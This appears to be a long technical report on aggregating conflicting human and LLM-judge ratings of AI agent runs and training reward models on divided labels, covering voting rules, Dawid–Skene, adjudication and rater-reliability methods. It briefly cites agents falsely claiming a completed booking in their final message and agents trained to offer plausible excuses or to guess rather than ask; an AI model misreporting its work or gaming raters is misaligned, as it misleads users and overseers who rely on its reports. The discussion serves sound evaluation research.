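One advantage of a published rule is that everyone can know it in advance. Struchiner and colleagues summarise legal philosophers' arguments that following a rule's text takes less time and effort than weighing every consequence, may lead to fewer mistakes overall, and lets people with different values know what to expect. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* uses a mathematical model to argue that flexible rules allow justified exceptions but also let cheaters use plausible excuses, so rigid rules can protect cooperation when people's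 motives are hard to see. Similarly, if raters accept any good reason for departing from an instruction, agents trained on their ratings may learn to supply reasons that sound good.

The main objection to a published rule is that its author can't foresee every case. If a rule bans dogs, raters who apply it faithfully will all agree that a guide dog has to leave, and their agreement will hide that the rule produced a bad result.

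The user's intention seems the best standard for judging compliance, with experts deciding whether the output is true. But the user is usually absent when raters label data, so raters need a rule such as Rosset and colleagues' "reasonable user" instead. Experts may be able to apply such a rule fairly well. In Martínez's study, lawyers with a financial incentive correctly predicted the majority's reading about four times in five. Developers could test this for agents by asking raters to predict users' verdicts and comparing those predictions with the users' actual verdicts.

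## Combining conflicting verdicts into one label

Most training sets and leaderboards need one label per item, so when raters disagree, someone has to combine their verdicts. Suppose an agent says in its final message that it has booked a table. Three lay raters pass the run, and two experts fail it because the last screenshot shows no confirmation. Suppose also that there is a correct verdict, that experts reach it 90% of the time and lay raters 70% of the time, and that pass and fail were equally likely before anyone voted.

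### Majority vote

A majority vote needs only the verdicts. The label is the most common verdict, perhaps reported with its share of the vote. Here the run passes by three votes to two.

The main weakness of majority voting is that a careless vote counts as much as an expert one, so the result depends on how many raters of each kind the developer hired. Xu and Jurgens warn that the true experts may be outnumbered on complex tasks. Hiring equal numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the vote can tie. MultiPref's official label is a majority vote over all four raters, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, but that vote ties on the roughly 265 comparisons where both crowdworkers opposed both experts.

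Majority voting is still a reasonable choice when raters are about equally good. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) favours it because it is easy to understand and needs no training data. The paper also cites studies in which majority voting beat more complex methods on panels of 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

An accuracy-weighted vote also needs an estimate of how often each rater is right, preferably from runs with verified answers. An expert says "fail" about 90% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones, so an expert's "fail" multiplies the odds of failure by nine. A lay rater's "pass" multiplies the odds of success by 7/3. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and a rater who is right with probability *p* gets the weight

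$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An expert's vote has a weight of ln(9) = 2.20, and a lay rater's has a weight of ln(7/3) = 0.85. The two experts' fail votes add up to 4.40, and the three lay raters' pass votes add up to 2.55. The difference of 1.85 converts to an 86% probability that the run failed. If only one expert had voted, the probability of a pass would have been 59%.

If all errors are independent, this five-person panel would be right 93% of the time by majority vote and 95% by weighted vote. The lay raters affect the weighted result only when the experts disagree with each other, because it would take six lay raters to outweigh two experts.

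Pass and fail are rarely equally likely in practice. For example, 27% of Lù and colleagues' agent runs succeeded. At that rate, a run that one expert failed and three lay raters passed would have a 66% probability of being a failure, so the combined label would be "fail".

The method fails when its weights are wrong, and 20 verified runs are too few to estimate a weight accurately. An expert who gets 18 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 97%, so the correct weight could be as low as 0.85, the same as a lay rater's, or as high as 3.5. A single weight also ignores differences in a rater's accuracy across types of question. Someone who is good at spotting false booking messages may be no better than anyone else at guessing whether a user would accept OpenTable.

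Some methods need no verified answers because they weight raters by how often they agree with the panel's consensus. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes one such method, *Wawa*. The reasoning is circular, since outnumbered experts' votes lose weight each time the experts are right and the others are wrong. In a simulation for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), consensus-based weights barely improved on a plain majority, and with three votes per item they made no difference.

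### Three raters, one mistake

The calculations so far assume that raters make their mistakes independently. But the three lay raters may all have passed the run because they trusted the agent's final message. In that case the second and third votes add nothing to the first, and the three should count as one:

| Votes | Majority | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts fail, three independent lay raters pass | Pass | 86% fail |
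| One expert fails, three independent lay raters pass | Pass | 59% pass |
| One expert fails, three lay raters pass through one shared misreading | Pass | 79% fail |

The last two rows have the same raters, accuracy and votes. The verdict changes only because the lay raters' errors are no longer independent in the last row.

Shared errors are usually partial, and statisticians estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth from the average correlation *ρ* between two raters' errors:

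$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

However large the panel, the number of independent voters it is worth never exceeds 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between voters. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, gives an example in which a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones. The formula describes how much the vote share varies by chance, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* also proves that, as a panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which something makes the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right.

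Suppose 20% of runs end with a misleading message that only one lay rater in ten sees through, and lay raters are right 85% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote gains much less from extra people:

| Lay raters voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

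Nine lay raters match one expert in the first case. In the second, no number of them ever will.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene published their method in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. The method requires a record of which rater gave each verdict, but no correct answers. It estimates each rater's error rate separately for successful runs and failed runs. This suits lenient lay raters, who may pass many failed runs while rarely failing a good one.

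*DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for viewers' engagement, used the algorithm and lists its steps. Applied to agent runs, they are:

1. Give each run a provisional verdict, usually the majority's.
2. Treat those verdicts as correct, and work out how often each rater passes successful runs and how often each passes failed ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each run succeeded.
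4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

In step 3, the probability that the correct verdict on run *i* is *k* is proportional to

$$\pi_k \prod_j P_j(v_{ij} \mid k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common verdict *k* is overall, and $P_j(v_{ij} \mid k)$ is how often rater *j* gives the verdict they gave here when *k* is correct. The output is a probability for each run and a table of error rates for each rater. Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent once the correct verdict is known, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the model's key assumption.

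When that assumption holds, the algorithm can work very well. In the retail simulation, which generated every vote independently, it beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points, and by 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms.

It can fail badly when the larger group shares a mistake. Suppose the same three lay raters and two experts judge 100 runs. Everyone correctly judges 40 clear successes and 40 clear failures. The other 20 runs are failures with misleading final messages. All three lay raters pass these runs, and both experts fail them.

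Step 1 marks those 20 runs as successes. In step 2, the lay raters appear perfect, while the experts appear to have failed 20 of 60 successful runs. Step 3 keeps the wrong labels because the lay raters, who appear never to pass a failed run, passed all 20. The algorithm ends up rating the lay raters 100% accurate and the experts 80% accurate, when the truth is the reverse.

Starting from the experts' verdicts wouldn't solve the problem. If errors are independent, three people are less likely than two to keep making the same mistake on the same runs, so the wrong solution fits the data better than the right one. Even supplying the correct answer for two of the 20 misleading runs would leave the other 18 marked as successes.

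A safer approach is to estimate error rates from verified runs alone and give raters who tend to make the same mistakes less than one vote each. The verified runs must include some misleading ones, since all five raters look perfect on the 80 clear runs. The next section covers other methods, which estimate raters' reliability while training the reward model.

### Expert adjudication

In adjudication, an expert reviews the items on which raters disagreed, along with the evidence and sometimes the raters' reasons, and gives each item a final label, ideally with an explanation. A group can also adjudicate its own disagreements. In *PO-EMO* (Haider, Eger and colleagues, 2020), a study of emotions in poetry, three annotators took a majority vote on each line and discussed the lines that the vote didn't settle.

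Adjudication saves expert time. If three independent lay raters judge every run first, they will be unanimous on 37% of runs, and an expert needs to judge only the other 63%. If the expert is correct on 90% of those, the final labels are 91% accurate, the same as with a weighted vote in which the expert judges every run.

The main failure is that an expert who reviews only disputed runs never sees the mistakes that all the lay raters made. With the misleading messages described above, about 15% of runs would receive a unanimous but wrong verdict. The final labels would be only 82% accurate, worse than if the expert had worked alone. Developers can detect these mistakes by also sending the expert a random sample of unanimous runs. In this example, a sample of 50 would contain about 12 wrong verdicts.

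Unanimous raters are wrong more often on some tasks than on others. In Hakimi and colleagues' study of German TikTok comments, the expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of all comments and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert hadn't seen the crowd's labels, which is good practice because an adjudicator who sees others' verdicts may defer to them.

Developers can also ask more raters before involving an expert. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for sentences in AI-written answers. Two annotators judged each sentence, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. After this first round, the researchers used Dawid–Skene to identify and remove several low-performing annotators. Removing them should help if they were careless, but it could make the labels worse if they had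 noticed errors that the others missed.

### Do more lay raters close the gap?

In the poetry study, which was not about compliance, Haider and colleagues asked ten crowdworkers which emotions each of 59 four-line stanzas made them feel. They then compared the crowd's most popular choices with the choices of two trained students of linguistics or literature, whom they call experts. Average kappa between the crowd and the experts rose fairly steadily as the number of workers grew from four to ten, but it reached only 0.24, compared with about 0.70 between the two experts.

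Haider and colleagues suggest that 20 or 30 workers might do better still, but the improvement would probably be small. When the researchers split the ten workers into two groups of five, the best average kappa between the groups was 0.32. Applying the earlier correction for averaged ratings to that figure suggests that even an unlimited crowd would reach a kappa of only about 0.34 with the experts. This is a rough estimate, because the two comparisons used different rules for choosing a label.

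The gap between experts and crowdworkers may reflect differences other than expertise. The experts read whole poems, while crowdworkers saw one stanza at a time. The experts also had a set of agreed labels to follow when in doubt. Once they had it, their kappa rose from 0.3–0.5 in the early batches to 0.6–0.8. Training had taught the experts to label alike, and adding more votes from untrained workers can't reproduce a convention those workers have never seen.

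A question with clearer answers gives a more hopeful result. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had crowdworkers sort pieces of biomedical abstracts into five categories, such as background and method. Each of the 3,177 pieces received 20 labels through each of two interfaces. A pathologist who had helped design the categories supplied the correct answers. A doctoral student in informatics also labelled everything, as an estimate of the best a non-specialist could do. With the better interface, and after the researchers had excluded workers they judged unreliable, the results were:

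| Source of the label | Matched the pathologist |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 49.0% |
| Dawid–Skene | 63.7% |
| Dawid–Skene with one accuracy figure per worker | 81.5% |
| Doctoral student | 85.9% |

Twenty crowdworkers can come close to one well-prepared person, but only with the right method. Most individual workers matched the pathologist only 20% to 30% of the time, so many were barely better than chance. The simpler version of Dawid–Skene may have done best because it has fewer numbers to estimate. But the 81.5% is the highest score from 48 combinations of interface, exclusion rule and method, and the researchers needed the pathologist's labels to pick it. With nobody excluded, the same method on the same interface scored only 51.7%.

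He et al. also tested adding many weak raters to a strong one. GPT-4 alone matched the pathologist 83.6% of the time. Adding the crowd's votes cut that to 58.3% under majority voting but raised it to 87.5% under the simpler Dawid–Skene method. A developer who adds lay raters' votes to an expert's could see either effect.

Adding raters can't correct a bias that most of them share, such as the crowd's generosity in the empathy study by Kumar and colleagues. A larger crowd would give a more precise average, but there is no reason to expect a stricter one.

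### Tests on judgments of AI outputs

The main 2026 tests of these methods on AI outputs use panels of LLM judges rather than people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families choose the better of two chatbot answers in RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known correct choices. The models also judged whether one sentence follows from another in the MNLI dataset, where the correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people.

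| Method | Chatbot answers | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92.7% | 72.0% |
| Dawid–Skene | 92.7% | 70.7% |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| Best single judge | 95.5% | 71.8% |
| Predicted majority if errors were independent | 99.5% | 94.0% |

By the formula for effective votes, the nine judges counted as about two independent votes on both tasks. Neither alternative to a simple majority helped much, even though the accuracy-weighted vote used the correct answers to set its weights. When all nine judges agreed on a sentence pair, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

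More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on RewardBench. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so three judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one model alone.

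A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed every individual judge.

Human panels may be more independent than model panels. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sets of language questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the human majority also defined the correct answers, so a mistake most annotators made would have counted as correct. The estimate therefore can't be used to detect the shared misreadings that matter most when lay raters outnumber experts.

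Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to choose the voting method. They found that one rule worked better when most judges shared errors, and another when the errors were concentrated in a smaller group. The second rule ranks decisions by how many judges outside that group support them. If lay raters were that group on a human panel, a "pass" that only they supported would be trusted less. When Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples to choose a rule for each of eight factuality datasets, plain majority voting won every time. Developers should therefore have evidence of a specific shared error before they replace majority voting.

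### When to keep more than one label

A single label makes sense when all the raters are answering the same question and the evidence can settle it, such as whether a booking went through. Publishing "60% pass" for the run at the start of this section would make a misreading look like a difference of opinion.

Two labels are better when the groups apply different standards and both are legitimate. For example, a combined score for the chatbot advice that Prakash and colleagues studied would hide answers that are easy to follow but wrong. Similarly, an OpenTable booking could carry one label for whether the user would accept it and another for whether the agent kept to the named website. Xu and Jurgens describe a method, NUTMEG, that estimates raters' competence but predicts a separate label for each group instead of treating all disagreement as error.

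*A label with its spread* suits borderline cases, where raters share a standard but disagree on whether the agent met it, such as whether a cup is "near" a plate. The spread should show how each group voted, because "three to two" could mean that lay raters and experts were both divided or that all the lay raters disagreed with all the experts. Jha recommends keeping every rater's individual label and stating which group supplied the reference labels. Keeping the individual labels also lets other researchers apply a different voting rule later.

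The share of votes for a label can differ from the probability that the label is correct. If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time and four say "pass", the probability of a pass is 93%, not 80%. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with actual accuracy on 39 sets of human labels. Majority vote shares generally understated accuracy, while Dawid–Skene's probabilities overstated it, probably in part because the algorithm counts shared errors as separate evidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.0 percentage points for majority voting and 13.6 for Dawid–Skene. Rescaling Dawid–Skene's probabilities with a single number, fitted to items with known answers, reduced its gap to 5.9 points.

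## Training a reward model on conflicting judgments

A developer who keeps every rater's label still has to turn the labels into a reward, because training needs a number for each response. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model introduced earlier, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the basis of the most common objective for reward models. It puts the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B at $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the answers' rewards and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Nothing in this formula depends on who the rater is. If many raters judge the same pair and a share *p* of them pick A, the best fit makes the predicted probability equal to *p*, which gives

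$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

### The hiring mix decides the sign

Suppose 70% of lay raters prefer A and 90% of experts prefer B. If the developer pools their labels, A's lead depends on how many of each group the developer hired:

| Lay share of the labels | Labels for A | Lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | A by 0.85 |
| 80% | 58% | A by 0.32 |
| 67% | 50% | None |
| 50% | 40% | B by 0.41 |
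| 0% | 10% | B by 2.20 |

In the 80% row, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58% of labels favour A, so A's reward is higher by ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32. With an even split, only 40% of labels favour A, so B's reward is higher by 0.41, even though no rater has changed their judgment.

Training can magnify a lead as small as 0.32. Developers usually penalise a language model for drifting from its starting behaviour. If *β* is the strength of that penalty, full training multiplies the model's original odds of writing A rather than B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. With *β* at 0.1, a model that began equally likely to write either answer would end up writing A 96% of the time under the 80% pool and B 98% of the time under the even pool.

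The effect also spreads to answers that nobody labelled, because a reward model is a network that can score any text it is given. If A is long and wrong and B is short and right, as in some of the pairs that Wu and Aji constructed, a pool made up mostly of lay raters trains the reward model to give longer answers higher scores.

Taking a majority vote before training makes matters worse. With enough raters on each pair, a 58% share becomes the label "A", and the reward model's training data no longer show that anyone disagreed. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the difference between its scores for the two answers in each pair. The difference averaged 1.57 where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. Where raters were most sharply split, it averaged 1.34, closer to the figure for an agreed winner than to the figure for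 a tie.

### Learning how far to trust each rater

Some methods add a number for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimate it along with the rewards. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, compare two ways to do this. An older model, Crowd-BT, gives rater *k* a probability $q_k$ of reporting the choice that the shared rewards imply, and otherwise has the rater report the opposite:

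$$P_k(A \text{ over } B) = q_k\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

Their own method multiplies the difference in reward by the rater's competence, $\beta_k$, which runs from −1 to 1:

$$P_k(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_k(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

The two formulas describe different kinds of bad rater. When A leads by 1, a rater with $q_k$ = 0.8 picks A 64% of the time, and a rater with $\beta_k$ = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time. When A leads by 8, the first picks A 80% of the time and the second 98%. Crowd-BT therefore suits a rater who clicks carelessly however obvious the answer is, while the competence formula suits one who misses small differences but sees large ones. A lay rater who can't tell that a tax rule is wrong fits neither description well, because that rater may be excellent on every other kind of question.

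Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the Crowd-BT idea to language models. They mostly use it with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the choices themselves, so that the language model's own probabilities imply a reward. Training alternates between judging the labels and learning from them. If the current model gives probability *p* to a rater's choice, and the rater's estimated reliability is $\eta_k$, the confidence that the label is correct is

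$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

The label then counts with weight *w* in favour of the rater's choice and 1 − *w* against it. The rater's new reliability is the average of *w* over all their labels. For example, if a rater with a reliability of 0.9 picks an answer to which the model already gives a probability of 0.8, *w* is 0.97. If the same rater picks the other answer, *w* is 0.69.

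The method can detect plain failures to follow instructions. In one example from another dataset, the prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 classifying a text about a film. Both answers gave the right number but broke the instruction by adding text. The answer labelled as worse added a one-line explanation, while the one labelled as better added a series of unrelated problems, some with wrong solutions, which was a far worse violation. The method's confidence in the original label was only 3.7%.

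Cao and colleagues estimated the reliability of each of the 227 raters in MultiPref. They tested the trained language models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Compared with ordinary DPO, their method raised the length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a version of Llama 3 and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a version of Mistral. A different LLM judge gave the same ordering.

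It is less clear that the gain came from knowing who gave each label, because the same method also helped on datasets with no information about raters. Cao and colleagues treated all the labels in those datasets as the work of one imaginary person, and adding the method to DPO gained 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. Perhaps most of the gain comes from softening doubtful labels. Training on MultiPref with a single reliability shared by all 227 raters would test this. The gain also depends on the starting value for reliability. In the Mistral experiment, starting at 0.9 gave a win rate of 35.5%, while starting at 0.75 or 0.99 gave about 31%, compared with 28.5% for ordinary DPO.

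Most MultiPref raters have estimated reliabilities near the maximum, but a tail of raters falls well below it. Cao and colleagues call the raters in the tail noisy but don't report how many were crowdworkers and how many were experts, although MultiPref records this. The tail might contain careless crowdworkers, or specialists who kept noticing errors that others missed. The benchmark results don't show which explanation is right, because the verdicts come from an LLM judge, and the judges that Jha tested leaned towards the crowd's judgments.

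### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a teacher

A rater who is always wrong is useful, since a developer can reverse the labels. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this in training robots. Each teacher *k* compares pairs of trajectories, and the method learns a trust value $\alpha_k$ for the teacher together with one shared reward *R*:

$$P_k(\tau_1 \text{ over } \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))\big)$$

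Trust in a teacher rises when their choices match the current reward, drifts towards zero when their choices are unrelated to it, and turns negative when they consistently oppose it. Negative trust flips the teacher's labels. The teachers don't need to judge the same trajectories, because all their labels train the same reward network.

In one experiment, a simulated arm had to sweep an object into place, and one of four teachers gave reversed preferences. The arm succeeded about 85% of the time when training included estimating how reliable each teacher was, but almost never with a standard method that treated all teachers as equally reliable. In another experiment, a simulated running robot scored about 800 points with the same approach and at most 570 with the alternatives. When there were few comparisons to train on, a teacher who gave reversed preferences was often more useful than one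 who answered at random. With 500 comparisons from five teachers, replacing one of three random teachers with a reversed one raised a walking robot's score from 263 to 533.

All of these teachers were computer programs whose labels came from the true reward multiplied by 1, 0 or −1. Real raters are rarely so consistent. One trust value per person can't describe Wu and Aji's crowdworkers, who chose badly when length and truth conflicted but not when both answers were long. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also found that a teacher who reversed only some labels, at random, ended up with a trust value near zero or slightly above, so the method reduced that teacher's influence but did not invert the labels.

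### When the accurate raters are outnumbered

Like the Dawid–Skene algorithm, all of these methods can favor a mistaken majority, because they evaluate raters against a reward learned partly from those same raters' labels. In the pooled example, either A is better and lay raters are right 70% of the time and experts 10%, or B is better and lay raters are right 30% of the time and experts 90%. Both explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more data of the same kind can't show which is correct.

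The result depends instead on the starting point. Suppose a developer applies Cao and colleagues' updates to many comparisons like this one, with every rater's reliability starting at 0.9 and the model undecided. If 80% of the labels come from lay raters, the first update moves the model slightly towards A. This lowers the experts' estimated reliability, which moves the model further towards A, until an expert's vote for B counts as evidence for A. If lay raters and experts each supply half the labels, the same steps lead to B. Although the method is meant to correct for bad raters, its result depends on the mix of raters hired, and it is more confident in that result than simple pooling would be.

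Hosseini and colleagues start the reward at zero and let the majority of teachers set its direction, because reversing both the reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted labels unchanged. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable teachers and one reversed teacher, but in none with one reliable teacher and three reversed ones, where it inverted the labels of the only reliable teacher.

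Real experts agree with lay raters too often for such a complete reversal. The more likely harm is that an expert who looks reliable overall loses influence on the questions where expertise is needed. Suppose an expert agrees with the crowd on most items and so earns a reliability of 0.9. On one tax question, the crowd prefers a fluent false answer, and the model comes to favour it with 95% probability. The expert picks the correct answer. By Cao and colleagues' formula, the confidence in the expert's label is 32%, so the label now counts more for the false answer than against it.

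Cao and colleagues say their method might fail if the language model started out badly misaligned, with high confidence in wrong labels. They saw no sign of this. In tests with artificial noise, the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones, but the noise was random and so didn't include mistakes that most raters share.

As before, the remedy is a set of verified answers. Crowd-BT needs one to set the raters' initial competence, which Shejole and colleagues consider a drawback because such sets are costly and not always available. Hosseini and colleagues describe an earlier method that lets a rater's expertise vary with the situation and uses a small trusted set to choose the final model. This method seems better suited to lay raters and experts than giving each person a single score.

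### Disagreement as information

The methods so far treat disagreement as something to explain away. A developer can also use it to tell a strong preference from a weak one, as Kaufmann and colleagues do in ResponseRank. Their method ranks whole comparisons by how strong the preference seems to be, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps. Suppose raters were unanimous on one pair and split three to one on another, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the winners' leads in reward. The method maximises

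$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero, which is always ranked last. The product is largest when both leads are positive and the unanimous pair's lead is the larger. With only one comparison to rank, the product reduces to a single factor of the second kind, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

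Kaufmann and colleagues tested several measures of preference strength on MultiPref. Agreement among the four raters worked best, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 points. It also matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. The preference strength that raters reported added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance, and the time they took didn't help.

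These results come from real labels by crowdworkers and experts, but the method doesn't distinguish between them. If a lone expert objects to a false answer, the method treats the preference for that answer as weaker, just as it would if the lone dissenter were a careless crowdworker. The method also discards ties, so comparisons where both experts opposed both crowdworkers probably don't affect the reward.

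### A reward with a spread

Zhang and colleagues kept the divided comparisons and changed what the reward model predicts. Their model gives each answer a mean reward *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, so that an answer can be good on average and still divide people. The difference between two answers then has a mean of $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and a variance of

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

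where *ρ* allows for raters judging similar answers similarly. The model counts a difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Two pairs can have the same average lead of 0.5 for A and very different predicted verdicts:

| Verdict | Standard deviation of difference 0.5 | Standard deviation of difference 2 |
|---|---|---|
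| A much better | 2% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 48% | 19% |
| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| B much better | 0% | 16% |

An ordinary reward model could give both pairs the same gap. During training, Zhang and colleagues adjust the means and standard deviations to bring the predicted shares of labels closer to the shares the raters gave.

On MultiPref, the new model picked the answer that raters preferred about as often as a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels, with an accuracy of 0.664 against 0.663. It was better at identifying pairs that had sharply divided the raters. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair the raters agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection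 gives 1. For the Bradley–Terry model, they treated a small gap in reward as the sign of division, and it scored 0.458. The new model scored 0.615.

That is a real improvement, but the method is still not dependable because it gets the order wrong 38% of the time. About 11% of MultiPref's pairs were this divided, or roughly 55 of the 500 in the test if the proportion was the same, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.53 to 0.70. The Bradley–Terry result is within the range of chance, but all eight results for ordinary reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were below 0.5. A small gap in reward evidently doesn't indicate disagreement, perhaps because people disagree most strongly about answers that are very different.

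A developer could use the spread to find pairs that need an expert's attention, but it doesn't show who disagreed with whom. The spread is the same whether two crowdworkers disagree with two experts or each side has one of each. Zhang and colleagues didn't analyse the groups separately.

### Several rewards, and which one to optimise

If raters want different things, training on a single reward can produce behavior that none of them want. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simulated maze in which some users want the robot to go to one place and some to another. A robot trained on one pooled reward went to a place that suited neither group.

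Their method adds a hidden variable *z* that stands for what a particular rater wants, and makes the reward depend on it:

$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A,z) - r(B,z)\big)$$

One network estimates *z* from several of a rater's past choices, and another uses *z* to score new answers. Raters don't have to say anything about themselves, but each must label several pairs. MultiPref's raters would easily meet that requirement.

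Poddar and colleagues tested this on chatbot answers with two simulated users, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest. Their model predicted the users' choices correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for Bradley–Terry. The 50% was bound to be low because the researchers had removed the pairs on which the two users agreed. With four simulated users, the figures were 61% and 53%. Real raters would be harder to separate, and *z* might capture something other than expertise, such as patience or a preference for bullet points.

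Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, used real labels from crowdworkers who compared simulated robots' movements. Their model has four reward functions and a "gate" that looks at a trajectory *τ* and decides how much weight each should get:

$$r(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\tau)\, r_k(\tau)$$

On running and hopping tasks with labels from 100 people, robots trained this way scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 with one reward function. The advantage almost disappeared when only ten people supplied the labels, although the number of comparisons was the same. On arm-control tasks, where only ten people supplied labels, the averages were 74.6% and 73.4%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method helps most when raters use different criteria.

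That may be right, but the gate's only input is the trajectory, so the model must make the same prediction for a lay rater and a roboticist even when they disagree about the same two runs. It can learn how the importance of smoothness and speed varies between kinds of run, but not how it varies between people. Some of the gain may also come from using a larger model. And since the weighted sum is still one number fitted to pooled labels, the mix of raters hired still determines whose criteria count most.

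*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that none of its single-reward methods fitted a set of crowdsourced robot-control labels well. The paper suggests that the labels may mix several preferences, but careless labelling could also explain the poor fit.

Even if each group's reward is perfect, the developer still has to decide what to do when the rewards disagree. In the opening example, the lay reward favours A by 0.85 and the expert reward favours B by 2.20. To average them, the developer must again decide how much each group should count. Averaging the rewards can also give a different result from pooling the labels. With 70% of the weight on lay raters, pooled labels favour A by 0.08, but averaged rewards favour B by 0.07 because the experts are more nearly unanimous, which makes their reward gap larger. Poddar and colleagues point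 out that rewards learned from choices have no common scale across users. They replace each raw reward with the probability that the user would prefer the answer to others. This makes rewards comparable across users but doesn't determine how much each user should count.

Personalisation avoids the choice by inferring a separate reward for each user. This is reasonable for tone or length, but for a tax summary it could teach the system to give answers that sound convincing to users who can't spot errors. For instruction-following, it might be better to use an expert-trained model to rule out false answers and then rank the rest by the user's own preferences, though none of these studies tried this.

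### Choosing a method by the cause

Where raters have made mistakes, the labels need correcting. Reliability estimates can help correct scattered errors, but errors that raters share call for verified answers. Improving the labels may also help more than adding new ones. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) says that reward models and other automatic metrics already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can improve them further.

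If the instruction was ambiguous, no weighting of raters will recover what the user meant. The developer should clarify the instruction and collect new labels, or train the system to ask. If the system is trained to ask, the reward must not penalize asking. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge gave an average of 6.9 out of 10 to responses that asked the user for clarification, and 8.5 to responses that covered several interpretations at once. On a benchmark of real requests, they found six ambiguous cases where one model had asked for clarification, and the judge penalized it in five of them. Using such a judge as the reward would train agents to guess instead of asking.

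Where raters understand the instruction and the facts alike and still prefer different answers, the reward model should keep the difference. The evidence for each match varies a good deal:

| Cause of the disagreement | Method | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | Estimate each rater's reliability (Cao and colleagues) | Real lay raters and experts, not compared by group |
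| Consistently reversed labels | Learn positive or negative trust (Hosseini and colleagues) | Simulated teachers only |
| Errors shared by most raters | Anchor the reward to verified answers | Not tested with lay raters and experts in these studies |
| Ambiguous instructions | Clarify and label again | Not tested in these studies |
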